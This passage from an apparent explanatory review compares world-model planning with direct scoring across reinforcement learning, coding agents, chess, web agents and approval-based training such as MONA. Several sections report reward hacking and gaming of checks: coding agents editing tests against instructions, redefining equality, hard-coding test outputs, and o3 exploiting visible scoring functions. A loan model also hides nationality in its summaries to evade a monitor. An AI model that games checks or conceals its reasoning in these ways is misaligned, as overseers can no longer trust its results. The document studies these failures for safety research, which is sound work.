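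MR.Q predicted the next internal code more accurately than TD-MPC2 on most of the 17 tasks where the researchers compared them, so a poor world model doesn't explain the drop. On the task where a simulated one-legged robot has to stand, MR.Q's prediction error was about an eighth of TD-MPC2's, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 28 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 236.

Search hurt MR.Q on all 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, and helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of them. But on Gym, TD-MPC2 did better without search on four of the five tasks.

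Chang and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the actions in the training data and the actions whose value the system estimates. For each recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training moves the return estimate toward

target = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the policy network would take in s′. Without search, the policy network also controls the robot. If Q overrates one of its actions, the robot takes that action, earns less than expected, and the next updates lower the estimate.

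With search, the robot may take a different action in s′ from the one the policy network would choose. Suppose Q gives the policy network's action a return of 100 when the true return is 60. The search simulates that action, predicts that the robot will start to fall, and picks another action with a true return of 80. The robot does better, but the data now contain only what followed from the other action, so the estimate of 100 stays uncorrected. Training keeps using it in the targets for earlier steps, which spreads the error backward, as in Q-learning. The policy network makes this worse because it is trained to favor actions with high estimates, so it tends to settle on overrated ones.

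A system could avoid the mismatch by running the search to find the action for each target. At the usual settings, that would take 256 searches per training update, which is too much computation.

Measurements support this explanation. Adding search to MR.Q made its return estimates too high in nearly every task tested. Search improved its score on only one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, which also had the least overestimation. For TD-MPC2, overestimation was high on the tasks where search hurt performance. These are correlations, but the search procedure was the same and the world models were similar, so there are fewer alternative explanations than usual.

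*TD-M(PC)2* (2025) found the same problem in TD-MPC2 and measured how it grows as control gets harder. The return estimates were off by 15 percent for a robot with four action dimensions, 231 percent for one with 36, and 2,159 percent for a running humanoid with 61. The paper proves a bound on the planner's performance in which world-model errors and return-estimate errors contribute separately. Compared with choosing a single action by its estimated return, simulating H steps multiplies the planner's dependence on the estimate by at most γᴴ⁻¹. This guarantees little protection from a bad estimate when the simulation is short. If γ is 0.99 and H is 3, the guaranteed reduction in dependence is only 2 percent.

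### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues' repair, called MRS.Q, leaves the search in place and makes the return estimates more pessimistic. It trains ten estimates and uses the lowest:

target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, π(s′)), …, Q₁₀(s′, π(s′)))

The search uses the same minimum to value the state where each simulation ends. MR.Q already took the lower of two estimates in its targets, but this wasn't enough once search collected the data.

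Taking the lowest of ten estimates, like taking the lower of two, mainly penalizes uncertain states. If the ten estimates have independent Gaussian errors, the lowest is on average about one and a half standard deviations below the true value. A familiar end state worth 80, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2, would get a value of about 77, while an unfamiliar one worth 90, with a standard deviation of 20, would get about 59. The search therefore avoids states that the estimates may overrate, but here it also rejects the better state.

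| System | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On Gym, the repair mostly removes the harm from search, since the confidence intervals for 1.46 and 1.54 overlap. Search clearly helps on the humanoid tasks, especially those with hands, and slightly hurts on the Control Suite. MRS.Q also makes a few smaller changes to MR.Q, but taking the minimum matters most on Gym. Using two estimates instead of ten lowered the Gym score by 0.63. Averaging the ten estimates at the end of each simulation, while still using the minimum in training, lowered the score by 0.33. Both training and search therefore need protection from overestimates.

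A planner with perfect return estimates can still fail if its search never tries a good sequence of actions. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states, each with one action that leads forward and nine that lead to a dead end. If a planner tries 1,000 random sequences, the chance that at least one avoids the dead end is about 63 percent for sequences of three actions and one in ten million for sequences of ten.

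### Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A planner can also have complete information about an outcome and still score it by the wrong standard. This happens when a system writes programs, runs them and keeps whichever passes the most tests. The test results are exact, but a program can pass the tests without working as the developers want.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The agents wrote and revised programs, and an outer search used the visible tests to decide which versions to develop further. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the features in ways the specification required.

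One task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. During one search, an agent produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search selected a later version, a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

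All of the regret here comes from the outcome score, because the search used real test results and there is no prediction to correct. The search only compares pass rates and doesn't forecast how the program will behave later, though a developer might take a passed test as a sign of that.

Most failures in *SpecBench* were less blatant. In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the parts didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, which probably overstates how much occurred. An agent that couldn't make the parts work together would also show a gap, even if no search had selected its program for a misleading score. The compiler case is stronger evidence because the search rejected a better program.

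Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. A longer search had more chances to improve a real program, but also to find one that only looked good on the tests.

Scoring errors are also exploited in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs that search for mathematical objects. A fixed piece of code, the verifier, runs each program and scores the result. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known constructions for several problems, but it also exploited gaps in the verifiers. For example, some verifiers checked a condition such as positivity only at selected points, so a function can get the full score while being negative between them.

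*math discovery at scale* describes another case, a search for polygons in which each vertex has four other vertices at the same distance. The first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Four points packed very close together are at nearly the same distance from any faraway vertex, so such a verifier can give a passing score to a shape that doesn't solve the problem, even though it has the position of every point.

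### Agents that cheat without an outer search

Individual coding agents can also favor passing the tests over doing the task, even when no outer search compares their programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks in one set of realistic software repairs, but only 2.9 percent in a set of shorter programming problems altered in the same way.

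Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests failed raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent on one set of tasks, and slightly improved their results on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found similar behavior in newer models. The models had to make difficult repairs to large open-source projects, and the official solutions had been removed from the environment. Nearly every model sometimes looked for an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks. These attempts earned no reward because there was no answer to find. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in earlier training environments where answers were available. If so, the exploitation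 happened during training, when a copied answer earned the same reward as a real solution.

### Better predictions can make a wrong score more harmful

Improving the world model doesn't change any plan's value error, V(o) − V*(o). Better predictions can lead the planner to a plan with a larger value error, because the planner can choose a trick only if it predicts that the trick will raise its score.

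Suppose the hospital's world model correctly predicts the effects of hiring staff and running double shifts but leaves out record-keeping, so it predicts that the recorded wait will stay at 60 minutes if the hospital stops recording arrivals. The planner hires staff, and patients wait 40 minutes. An engineer then fixes the model, so it correctly predicts that the recorded wait would fall to 0 if the hospital stopped recording arrivals. The planner now chooses that plan, and patients wait 60 minutes. The planner was already wrong to value the recorded wait instead of the actual one, but the prediction error had kept that mistake from changing its choice.

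An agent that can read its scoring rule is in a similar position to the improved planner, since it can work out which actions would score well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests AI models, gives some evidence that seeing the rule leads to more gaming. OpenAI's o3 gamed its scoring in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set where it could see the whole scoring function. On one of those tasks, it did so in every run. METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model differed, so the visible scoring function may not be the only cause.

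More capable models don't always cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench*, models that did better on the original tasks generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of reward hacking in programming, found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less often. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

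Part of the disagreement comes from what the tests measure. On an impossible task, extra skill can raise the pass rate only through cheating, because there is no honest way to pass. On an ordinary task, extra skill also makes an honest solution easier to find. Developers may also have trained some models to avoid cheating, so comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of better prediction.

Repairs to stop an agent from gaming its score have to change the score or limit the agent's opportunity to game it. On *SpecBench*'s database task, adding visible tests that checked features in combination cut the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points, but on the compiler task, broader tests increased it by 25 points. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but made agents do worse on the original tasks. Letting agents stop and report a faulty task cut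 GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent on one set of tasks, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

In mathematics, people can sometimes state the standard exactly. For one of AlphaEvolve's constructions, Georgiev and colleagues used other AI systems to write a proof and translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A function that is positive only at the tested points can't pass this check if the theorem requires it to be positive everywhere. People still have to make sure that they stated the theorem they intended.

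## Does predicting the outcome first lead to better choices?

Predicting an outcome before choosing takes more computation but gives a planner no new information about the world. Lee and colleagues base their case for direct scoring on this point. In their setting, an AI agent must decide which of several machine-learning programs to run, and a world model predicts the outcome from the task description and the code. A direct scorer can use the same description and code, so no prediction can beat the best possible direct choice. In practice, whether predicting first improves a planner's choices varies from task to task.

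### The ceiling on what a prediction can add

Suppose that, given the description and the code, program A would score 0.7 on average and program B would score 0.5. A selector predicts both runs, with some randomness, and chooses A 80 percent of the time. It has only the description and the code to go on, so its randomness is unrelated to how the real runs turn out, and its expected score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. A direct scorer that always picks A averages 0.7. No other way of choosing from the same inputs can beat that, because its expected score is also a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.5. This holds for any size of model and any amount of simulation or written reasoning.

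The same ceiling applies to direct scorers, since an imperfect one also gets a weighted average. A planner with a perfect world model and a perfect outcome score would reach 0.7 too. The theorem therefore rules out one argument for predicting first, that a prediction supplies extra information about the plan, but it doesn't favor either design in practice. Lee and colleagues point out that it compares decision rules with the same information, not networks of the same size. Simulation gives a network more computation when choosing, which may bring it closer to the ceiling.

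The theorem also assumes that the selector gathers no new evidence. If the agent first trains program A on a small sample of the data, the result adds information that wasn't in the code, and the ceiling no longer holds. In the hospital example, a forecast computed from the managers' own files stays under the ceiling, but a two-week trial of double shifts on one ward can exceed it.

### How long a simulation can be before it costs more than it gives

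Lee and colleagues' regret bounds, introduced earlier, give a rough idea of when simulating first is better than scoring directly. The bound is 2(Hε + δ) for a predict-then-score planner that simulates H stages, and 2D for a direct scorer whose largest error is D. Here δ is the evaluator's largest error, and ε is the largest error, at any stage, in the world model's probability of an event at the next stage. The two bounds are equal when H = (D − δ)/ε, which is five stages if ε = 0.02, δ = 0.05 and D = 0.15. With these values, the predict-then-score bound is 0.22 for three stages and 0.50 for ten, while the direct bound is 0.30 for both. If the simulator is exact, ε is zero and the length of the simulation doesn't affect the bound.

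These are worst cases. ε covers every state the run could pass through, so one badly modeled state raises the bound even if runs rarely reach it. The calculation also favors the direct scorer by keeping D fixed as H grows. A process with 20 stages is usually harder to score directly than one with three, so D probably grows too, and the bound doesn't show how fast.

### A model of the whole log can pick the worse program every time

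Prediction can also go wrong because of what the world model learns to predict. In an example from Lee and colleagues, each run produces a log with one line for success or failure and ten other yes-or-no lines that don't matter. Program 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its other lines is "yes" with probability 0.1. For Program 2, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9.

The world model in this example is very simple. It has a single number for each program, which it uses as the probability of success and of "yes" on every other line. Fitting that number to the whole log gives the average over all 11 lines:

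program 1: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 ≈ 0.16

program 2: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.85

The planner then predicts that program 2 will succeed far more often and picks it every time, which lowers the probability of success by 0.5. If the same one-number model learns only from the success line, it predicts 0.8 for program 1 and 0.3 for program 2, so the planner picks program 1.

The model makes this mistake because it has to describe all 11 lines with one number. A model with a separate number for the success line would choose correctly no matter how many other lines there were. A large neural network is much more flexible than the one-number model, but its capacity is still limited, and a real log may contain thousands of words about training progress and only a few about the final score.

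Training a direct scorer to imitate a world model's choices would copy such mistakes. Training it on the winners of real runs avoids this. Lee and colleagues prove that its accuracy is then within √(2x) of the ceiling, where x is how far its average log loss exceeds the lowest possible. If x is 0.005, its accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below the ceiling.

### Choosing between programs without running them

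Lee and colleagues tested the argument with ForeCritic, a direct scorer that reads two programs and gives the probability that each would score better than the other. They built it by training an open model with 9 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of programs, labeled by which had scored better when run. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent before training. General-purpose language models were right 53 to 62 percent of the time. The best of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, reasons in writing before it chooses and was right 61.5 percent of the time.

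All the test tasks had also appeared in training, and many of the programs had appeared there in other pairs. ForeCritic was 71.5 percent accurate on the 501 pairs in which both programs were new.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting first, because only the direct scorer was trained on the results of real runs. The closest thing to a controlled test used one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which was right on 53.1 percent of pairs with written reasoning and 52.8 percent without it. Reasoning made almost no difference, but the model had no special training in predicting how programs run.

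Training also improves world models. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 executed programs to predict what a program would print, including error messages, training logs and its score. On 1,700 held-out programs, its prediction matched the real output 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for the best untrained model. On three tasks left out of training, the figures were 53.3 and 42.1 percent. Matching a program's output is a different test from picking the better of two programs, so the 77.9 percent can't be compared with ForeCritic's 79.4 percent. But the gain from training suggests that the untrained judges are a poor guide to how well a predict-then-score planner could do.

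Ko and colleagues then ran search methods from the same starting points, with and without the predicted output. When a language model compared four candidate programs in pairs, its picks reached an average leaderboard percentile of 15.4 with the predictions and 13.0 with the code alone. When it combined the four into a new program, the averages were 20.6 and 14.0. This time prediction had the advantage in training, since the world model was trained on half a million runs and the judge that read only the code was not. A fair test would train both designs on the same runs, which neither team did.

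### Chess, where the rules predict every move

In chess, a program can predict the result of its own move perfectly by applying the rules. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* to compare two ways of choosing a move. They took positions from online games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, estimate the chance of winning. The action-value network is a direct scorer: it takes a position and a move and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The state-value network takes only a position. To choose a move with it, the program tries each legal move, has the network estimate the opponent's chance of winning from the resulting position, and picks the move that makes this chance lowest.

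The direct scorer solved 83.3 percent of a set of puzzles, compared with 77.5 percent for the state-value network. But the direct scorer had trained on about 1.6 billion examples and the state-value network on 55 million, because Stockfish had scored every legal move in each position for the direct scorer, and a typical position has about 30. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which both networks trained on 40 million examples. The table shows playing strength in Elo points, relative to a third network that learned to copy Stockfish's chosen move.

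| Training data | Action-value network | State-value network |
|---|---|---|
| Same games, about 30 times as many examples for action values | +492 | +257 |
| Same number of examples | +252 | +264 |

With equal data, the difference is well within the margin of error. Predicting one move exactly brought no clear advantage, probably because a network can easily learn what a single move does to the board. The direct scorer's lead in the first test may still matter when games are scarce, since each position yields many more training examples. However, labeling them takes Stockfish about 30 times as much work.

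Looking further ahead does help. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included two engines, Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, each in three versions. The first version plays the move its policy network rates highest. The second uses the value network to score the position after each legal move. The third is the full engine, using both networks in a search with 400 simulations.

| Engine | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Full search |
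|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |

Leela's value network is rated 126 Elo above its policy network, so by the usual Elo formula it would score about 67 percent in a match against it. Full search adds another 440 Elo, which corresponds to scoring about 93 percent against the value network alone. The first gain may not come entirely from looking one move ahead, because the two networks learn different things. The second comes from a deeper search with the same networks.

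The board and the rules already determine which moves are best under perfect play, so search gives Leela no new evidence about the position, and an ideal direct scorer wouldn't need it. Leela's networks are far from ideal, and search partly compensates by computing consequences that they miss.

A direct scorer can learn some of what a search would find if it trains on the search's results. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had 270 million parameters and learned from 15 billion Stockfish evaluations. It reached 2299 in the tournament without search, while the version of Stockfish that supplied the evaluations reached 2711.

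### Web agents that predict the next page

On the web, a planner has to learn to predict what its actions will do, and some actions, such as placing an order, can't be undone. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an agent that uses the language model GPT-4o to describe what would change after each possible click or entry, then to rate whether the predicted result completes the task, is on track or is wrong. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, WebDreamer succeeded 23.6 percent of the time, compared with 17.6 percent for an agent that chose its next action directly and 26.2 percent for one that explored the real pages and backtracked. The exploring agent took four to five times as long as WebDreamer, and it can't safely backtrack on live websites.

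Most of WebDreamer's benefit came from predicting the result of each action, rather than from comparing several actions. When Gu and colleagues removed the prediction and had the model rate each action directly, it did only slightly better than the simple agent and much worse than the full system. The quality of the predictions also mattered. With a small untrained world model, the success rate was 17.2 percent, no better than with no planning. Training that model on about 3 million recorded web interactions raised the rate to 21.9 percent.

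Predicting two or three steps ahead helped less than predicting one. When WebDreamer simulated a second action, it tended to propose one that sounded useful but wasn't available on the predicted page. Every path then looked plausible, and the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares direct scoring with several kinds of prediction on the same 200 tasks from WebArena, another set of simulated websites.

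| What the scorer receives | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Current page and action, with no prediction | 18.0% |
| Changes predicted by an untrained model | 17.5% |
| Whole next page predicted by a trained model | 14.5% |
| Changes predicted by a trained model | 22.0% |

The best version completed only eight more tasks than direct scoring, which could be chance. The poor result for predicting whole pages fits Lee and colleagues' log example. A page is about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and most of it stays the same after a click, so when a model learns to reproduce the whole page, little of its training goes toward predicting what changes.

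Accurate predictions would have helped much more. Chae and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the right action from a list of ten. It succeeded 53 percent of the time when it saw only the current page and 73 percent when it also saw the actual page each action would lead to. In another test, four language models had to pick the real next page from two similar options, and they were right only about 55 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seeing the real next page also gives a model new evidence, so the 73 percent doesn't show how well it could do with its own predictions.

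Stronger agents may gain less from predicting outcomes first. In *How to Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks including WebShop, a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The table gives each agent's reward as a share of what it would get with an exact simulator.

| Agent and task | No world model | Untrained world model | Trained world model |
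|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), WebShop | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 (31B), WebShop | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 (8B), ALFWorld | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 (31B), ALFWorld | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The larger agent chose well without a world model. An untrained world model made its choices much worse, and a trained one improved its results only slightly. The agents without a world model named one action, while the others proposed five and rated the predicted results, so some of the smaller agent's gain may come from considering more options.

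### Leaving the simulation to code

Another way to keep wrong predictions out of a plan is to have ordinary code make the predictions. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, tested this with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option on a list without writing out any reasoning. Lee and colleagues had also tried Jev on their program pairs, and it was right on only 56.0 percent of them.

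The first test used games in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, with all the payoffs visible. In one game, action B gives Jev 54, 2 or 83 points, depending on what the opponent does, and C gives 86, 85 or 62. The opponent always does best with its third action, so B is the right choice, even though C has the better average. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79, but gave B a probability of 0.96 once the researchers added the opponent's choice to the input.

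In the 90 games where the best average was misleading, as it is here, Jev chose correctly 33 percent of the time by itself and 98 percent when it was given the opponent's action. When the researchers asked Jev to predict that action in a separate call, it was right 90 percent of the time, and when they added its prediction to the input, it chose correctly 94 percent of the time. Telling Jev to rule out the opponent's bad actions first, within a single call, hardly helped.

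This is good evidence that predicting first can help even when it adds no information. The payoff table, the model and its training were the same, and only the division into two steps changed. The result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' theorem, because a perfect direct scorer would have found every answer in the table. Jev fell far short of that as a direct scorer, and the separate prediction brought it much closer.

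Splitting the task works only if the prediction is good. In ALFWorld, Jev often made mistakes such as putting a dirty knife straight into a drawer when the task was to put a clean one there. When the task didn't list the steps in order, Jev predicted the correct next step only a third of the time at such points. Adding its own prediction to the input raised its correct choices from 6 to 33 percent, and adding the correct prediction raised them to 92 percent.

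Yang and colleagues then had code try every available command in an exact copy of the game before each decision. Jev was shown what the game would print after each command and which new commands would become possible. It completed 116 of 134 games, compared with 42 without this help. A simple rule that matched words in the task to words in the same information completed only 18, so good judgment mattered as well as good prediction. The copy can also give Jev new evidence, such as what is inside a closed cupboard, and a robot in a real kitchen would have no such copy. The study tested only one judgment model, so others may not need prediction and judgment to be separated.

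### Changing the goal

A planner that predicts outcomes separately may be worth having even if it chooses less accurately, because its world model can be used with a new outcome score without retraining. Suppose the hospital's direct scorer correctly identifies which of two plans would give the shorter wait 79 percent of the time, while its predict-then-score planner does so 70 percent of the time. If the managers then decide to count deaths as well, the 79 percent figure doesn't measure how well the direct scorer ranks plans by the new standard.

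The managers could retrain the direct scorer. If their records include deaths, they can rescore the old plans without trying them again. But if the scorer learned from administrators' ratings, the administrators would have to rate the plans again by the new standard. Separate prediction therefore helps most when goals change often or new ratings are hard to get.

A robot experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates this kind of reuse. Jev controlled a simulated arm by choosing among skills such as lifting a box or closing the gripper, while code worked out the movements. On the original stacking task, Jev succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts and a hand-written controller in 8. The researchers then gave five new instructions, such as to put one particular box on another, and left the skills unchanged. Jev succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts and the hand-written controller in 3. The hand-written controller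 was bound to do badly because it still pursued the original goal, so it is more informative that Jev did about as well on the new goals as on the old one. The study didn't include a direct scorer retrained for each new instruction, so it doesn't show how much reuse reduces accuracy, if at all.

A new goal can make old prediction errors matter. The hospital's world model may always have misjudged how full the car park would be, but this was harmless while the score counted only waits. If the managers add parking to the score, the planner can start to choose plans that exploit that error. A world model that learns only what affects the old score, as MuZero's does, may lack the information needed to predict the new one.

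A predicted outcome can also help an agent improve a plan it rejects. Ko and colleagues used predicted error messages to revise programs before running them. A direct scorer might reject the same program, but its score wouldn't show which line to fix.

### Accuracy on average and accuracy under search

ForeCritic's 79.4 percent measures accuracy on program pairs that it didn't choose. As Ma and Zhao found with other scorers, average accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a scorer works in a search. The calculation by Lee and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which a less accurate judge needs 907 candidates to match a better one with eight, rests on simple assumptions. If true values and scores are jointly Gaussian, a judge that picks the better of two candidates with probability p has scores whose correlation with true value is

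ρ = sin(π(p − ½))

The winner's expected gain over an average candidate is then ρσE, where σ is the standard deviation of the true values and E is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, for n candidates. For p = 0.794, ρ is about 0.80, so choosing among eight candidates (E = 1.42) gives a gain of 1.14σ. For p = 0.615, ρ is only 0.35, so the same gain requires at least 907 candidates (E = 3.21).

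The calculation shows how slowly extra candidates make up for poor accuracy, but not how well either judge resists exploitation. It assumes that ρ stays the same however many candidates there are, so in the calculation a larger search always finds better programs. It also assumes that the candidates are independent, whereas an agent may write new programs in response to earlier scores. The two accuracies come from different test sets, and the calculation leaves out the work of writing 907 programs. Finally, a judge that compares pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case it has no single score for each program.

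Suppose one program in 1,000 is worthless but contains a trick that makes the judge prefer it to any other program. A random pair includes such a program only about 0.2 percent of the time, so this flaw in the judge could lower its measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A search over eight candidates would include such a program 0.8 percent of the time, but a search over 907 would include one about 60 percent of the time, and whenever it did, the judge would choose a worthless program.

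The same caution applies to a judge's confidence. When ForeCritic gave one program in a pair a probability above 0.9, it was right 95.2 percent of the time, but again, no search had selected these pairs for their high scores. In chess, the largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other chess programs. The two groups of players are hard to compare, but experienced players who studied the games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder. An opponent that calculates well is more likely to find such a mistake, as the attacks on Go programs also showed.

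Lee and colleagues tested ForeCritic in real searches. Two agents, AIDE and ML-Master, used it instead of running candidate programs, and ran only their final choice. AIDE's average score was 0.599, compared with 0.600 when it ran every candidate, and ML-Master's was 0.609, compared with 0.616. AIDE finished 4.4 times faster and ML-Master 7.5 times faster. When the less accurate Jev replaced ForeCritic, the averages fell to 0.499 for AIDE and 0.484 for ML-Master. There was only one run for each of ten tasks, and the averages combine different measures, including three for which a lower number is better, so a small loss from exploitation could easily have gone unnoticed.

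Ko and colleagues rely less on predictions. Their agent runs a program when the world model is unsure what the program will print, and always runs one whose predicted score is the best so far. The second rule tests the programs most likely to rank highly because the model overestimated their scores. Skipping the other programs cut running time by 30 to 40 percent compared with running every program the search selected, with no clear loss in the quality of the final programs.

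## Should a human judge see the plan or its predicted outcome?

For many plans, no formula gives a usable score, so developers ask a person, or a language model standing in for one, to rate them. They can show this judge either the plan itself or its predicted outcome. A judge who sees only the plan scores it directly, although a careful judge will probably predict the outcome before rating the plan.

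### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after thinking about it for, say, a few hours, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Consequences still matter, because the overseer should give higher ratings to actions they expect to turn out better. But the agent has no reason to prefer an action whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. In chess, it would play moves that the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

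Christiano expected mistakes in this design to do less damage than mistakes in an agent's goal. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a half-hearted agent, while an agent with the wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem. He also recognized that an agent seeking high ratings might find actions the overseer overrates because they are hard to understand.

The rating scale can cause errors too. Suppose the agent can cross a bridge or take a detour. It thinks that the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.995, because it wastes only a little time, the detour has a slightly higher expected rating than the bridge.

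### MONA rewards each step by foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for all the reward that follows it. MONA reinforces it only for

reward = immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like, but they can't use what later happens.

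MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return from an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. In ordinary training, the reward from the last step also reinforces the step that set it up, even if no overseer sees the connection. MONA does not pass that reward back to the earlier step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code, judged by separate tests. Both models received the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the writing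 of the tests.

In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision agreed with nationality every time and with the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time, so the model could raise its score by hinting at nationality in the rewritten text. The model with ordinary training did this through tone. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one, it described the same finances more negatively. The MONA model scored about as high as a model can without using nationality, and swapping nationalities didn't affect its results.

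The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, a sign error made it reward mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. *Do models say what they learn?*, an informal report on a related loan task, describes a chat model that learned to decide by nationality or gender but rarely gave either as a reason.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in two and collect the reward twice. The agent learned this trick with ordinary training, while with MONA it pushed in one box and stopped. In intermediate versions that optimized over several steps, longer horizons made the trick more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the approval was noisy.

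### The cost of relying on approval

MONA gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. They don't recommend the method for present systems, where developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking.

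MONA can still do better than copying an expert. If approval equals the expected return from letting the expert take over after the action, MONA picks the best next step given that the expert will handle the rest. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as the expert in every situation.

In practice, approval has to come from an imperfect judge. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with a score from two learned classifiers, calculated as the predicted chance of the intended behavior minus the predicted chance of hacking.

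| Training in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The MONA team released the data behind the first two rows, so those rows are not an independent replication. The run in the last row used only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn the trick, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety.

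The approval also has to be independent of real outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, then used the score of the result as the summary's approval. The frozen copy couldn't learn to cooperate, but the summaries could still influence it, and the model again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries.

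Even a forecast by someone other than the agent can bring the problem back. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well a summary will do. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and raise the price. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it would succeed. So Farquhar and colleagues consider approval safest when overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and ask whether the action would help. This is also the most restrictive option, since it rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out.

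### RLHS shows the judge what happens next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) got better results by showing judges more of the consequences of a language model's responses. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which judges compare responses and training reinforces the kind they prefer. Judges usually compare responses before anyone has acted on them, so their preference depends on their own forecast of the consequences, which a response can make too optimistic.

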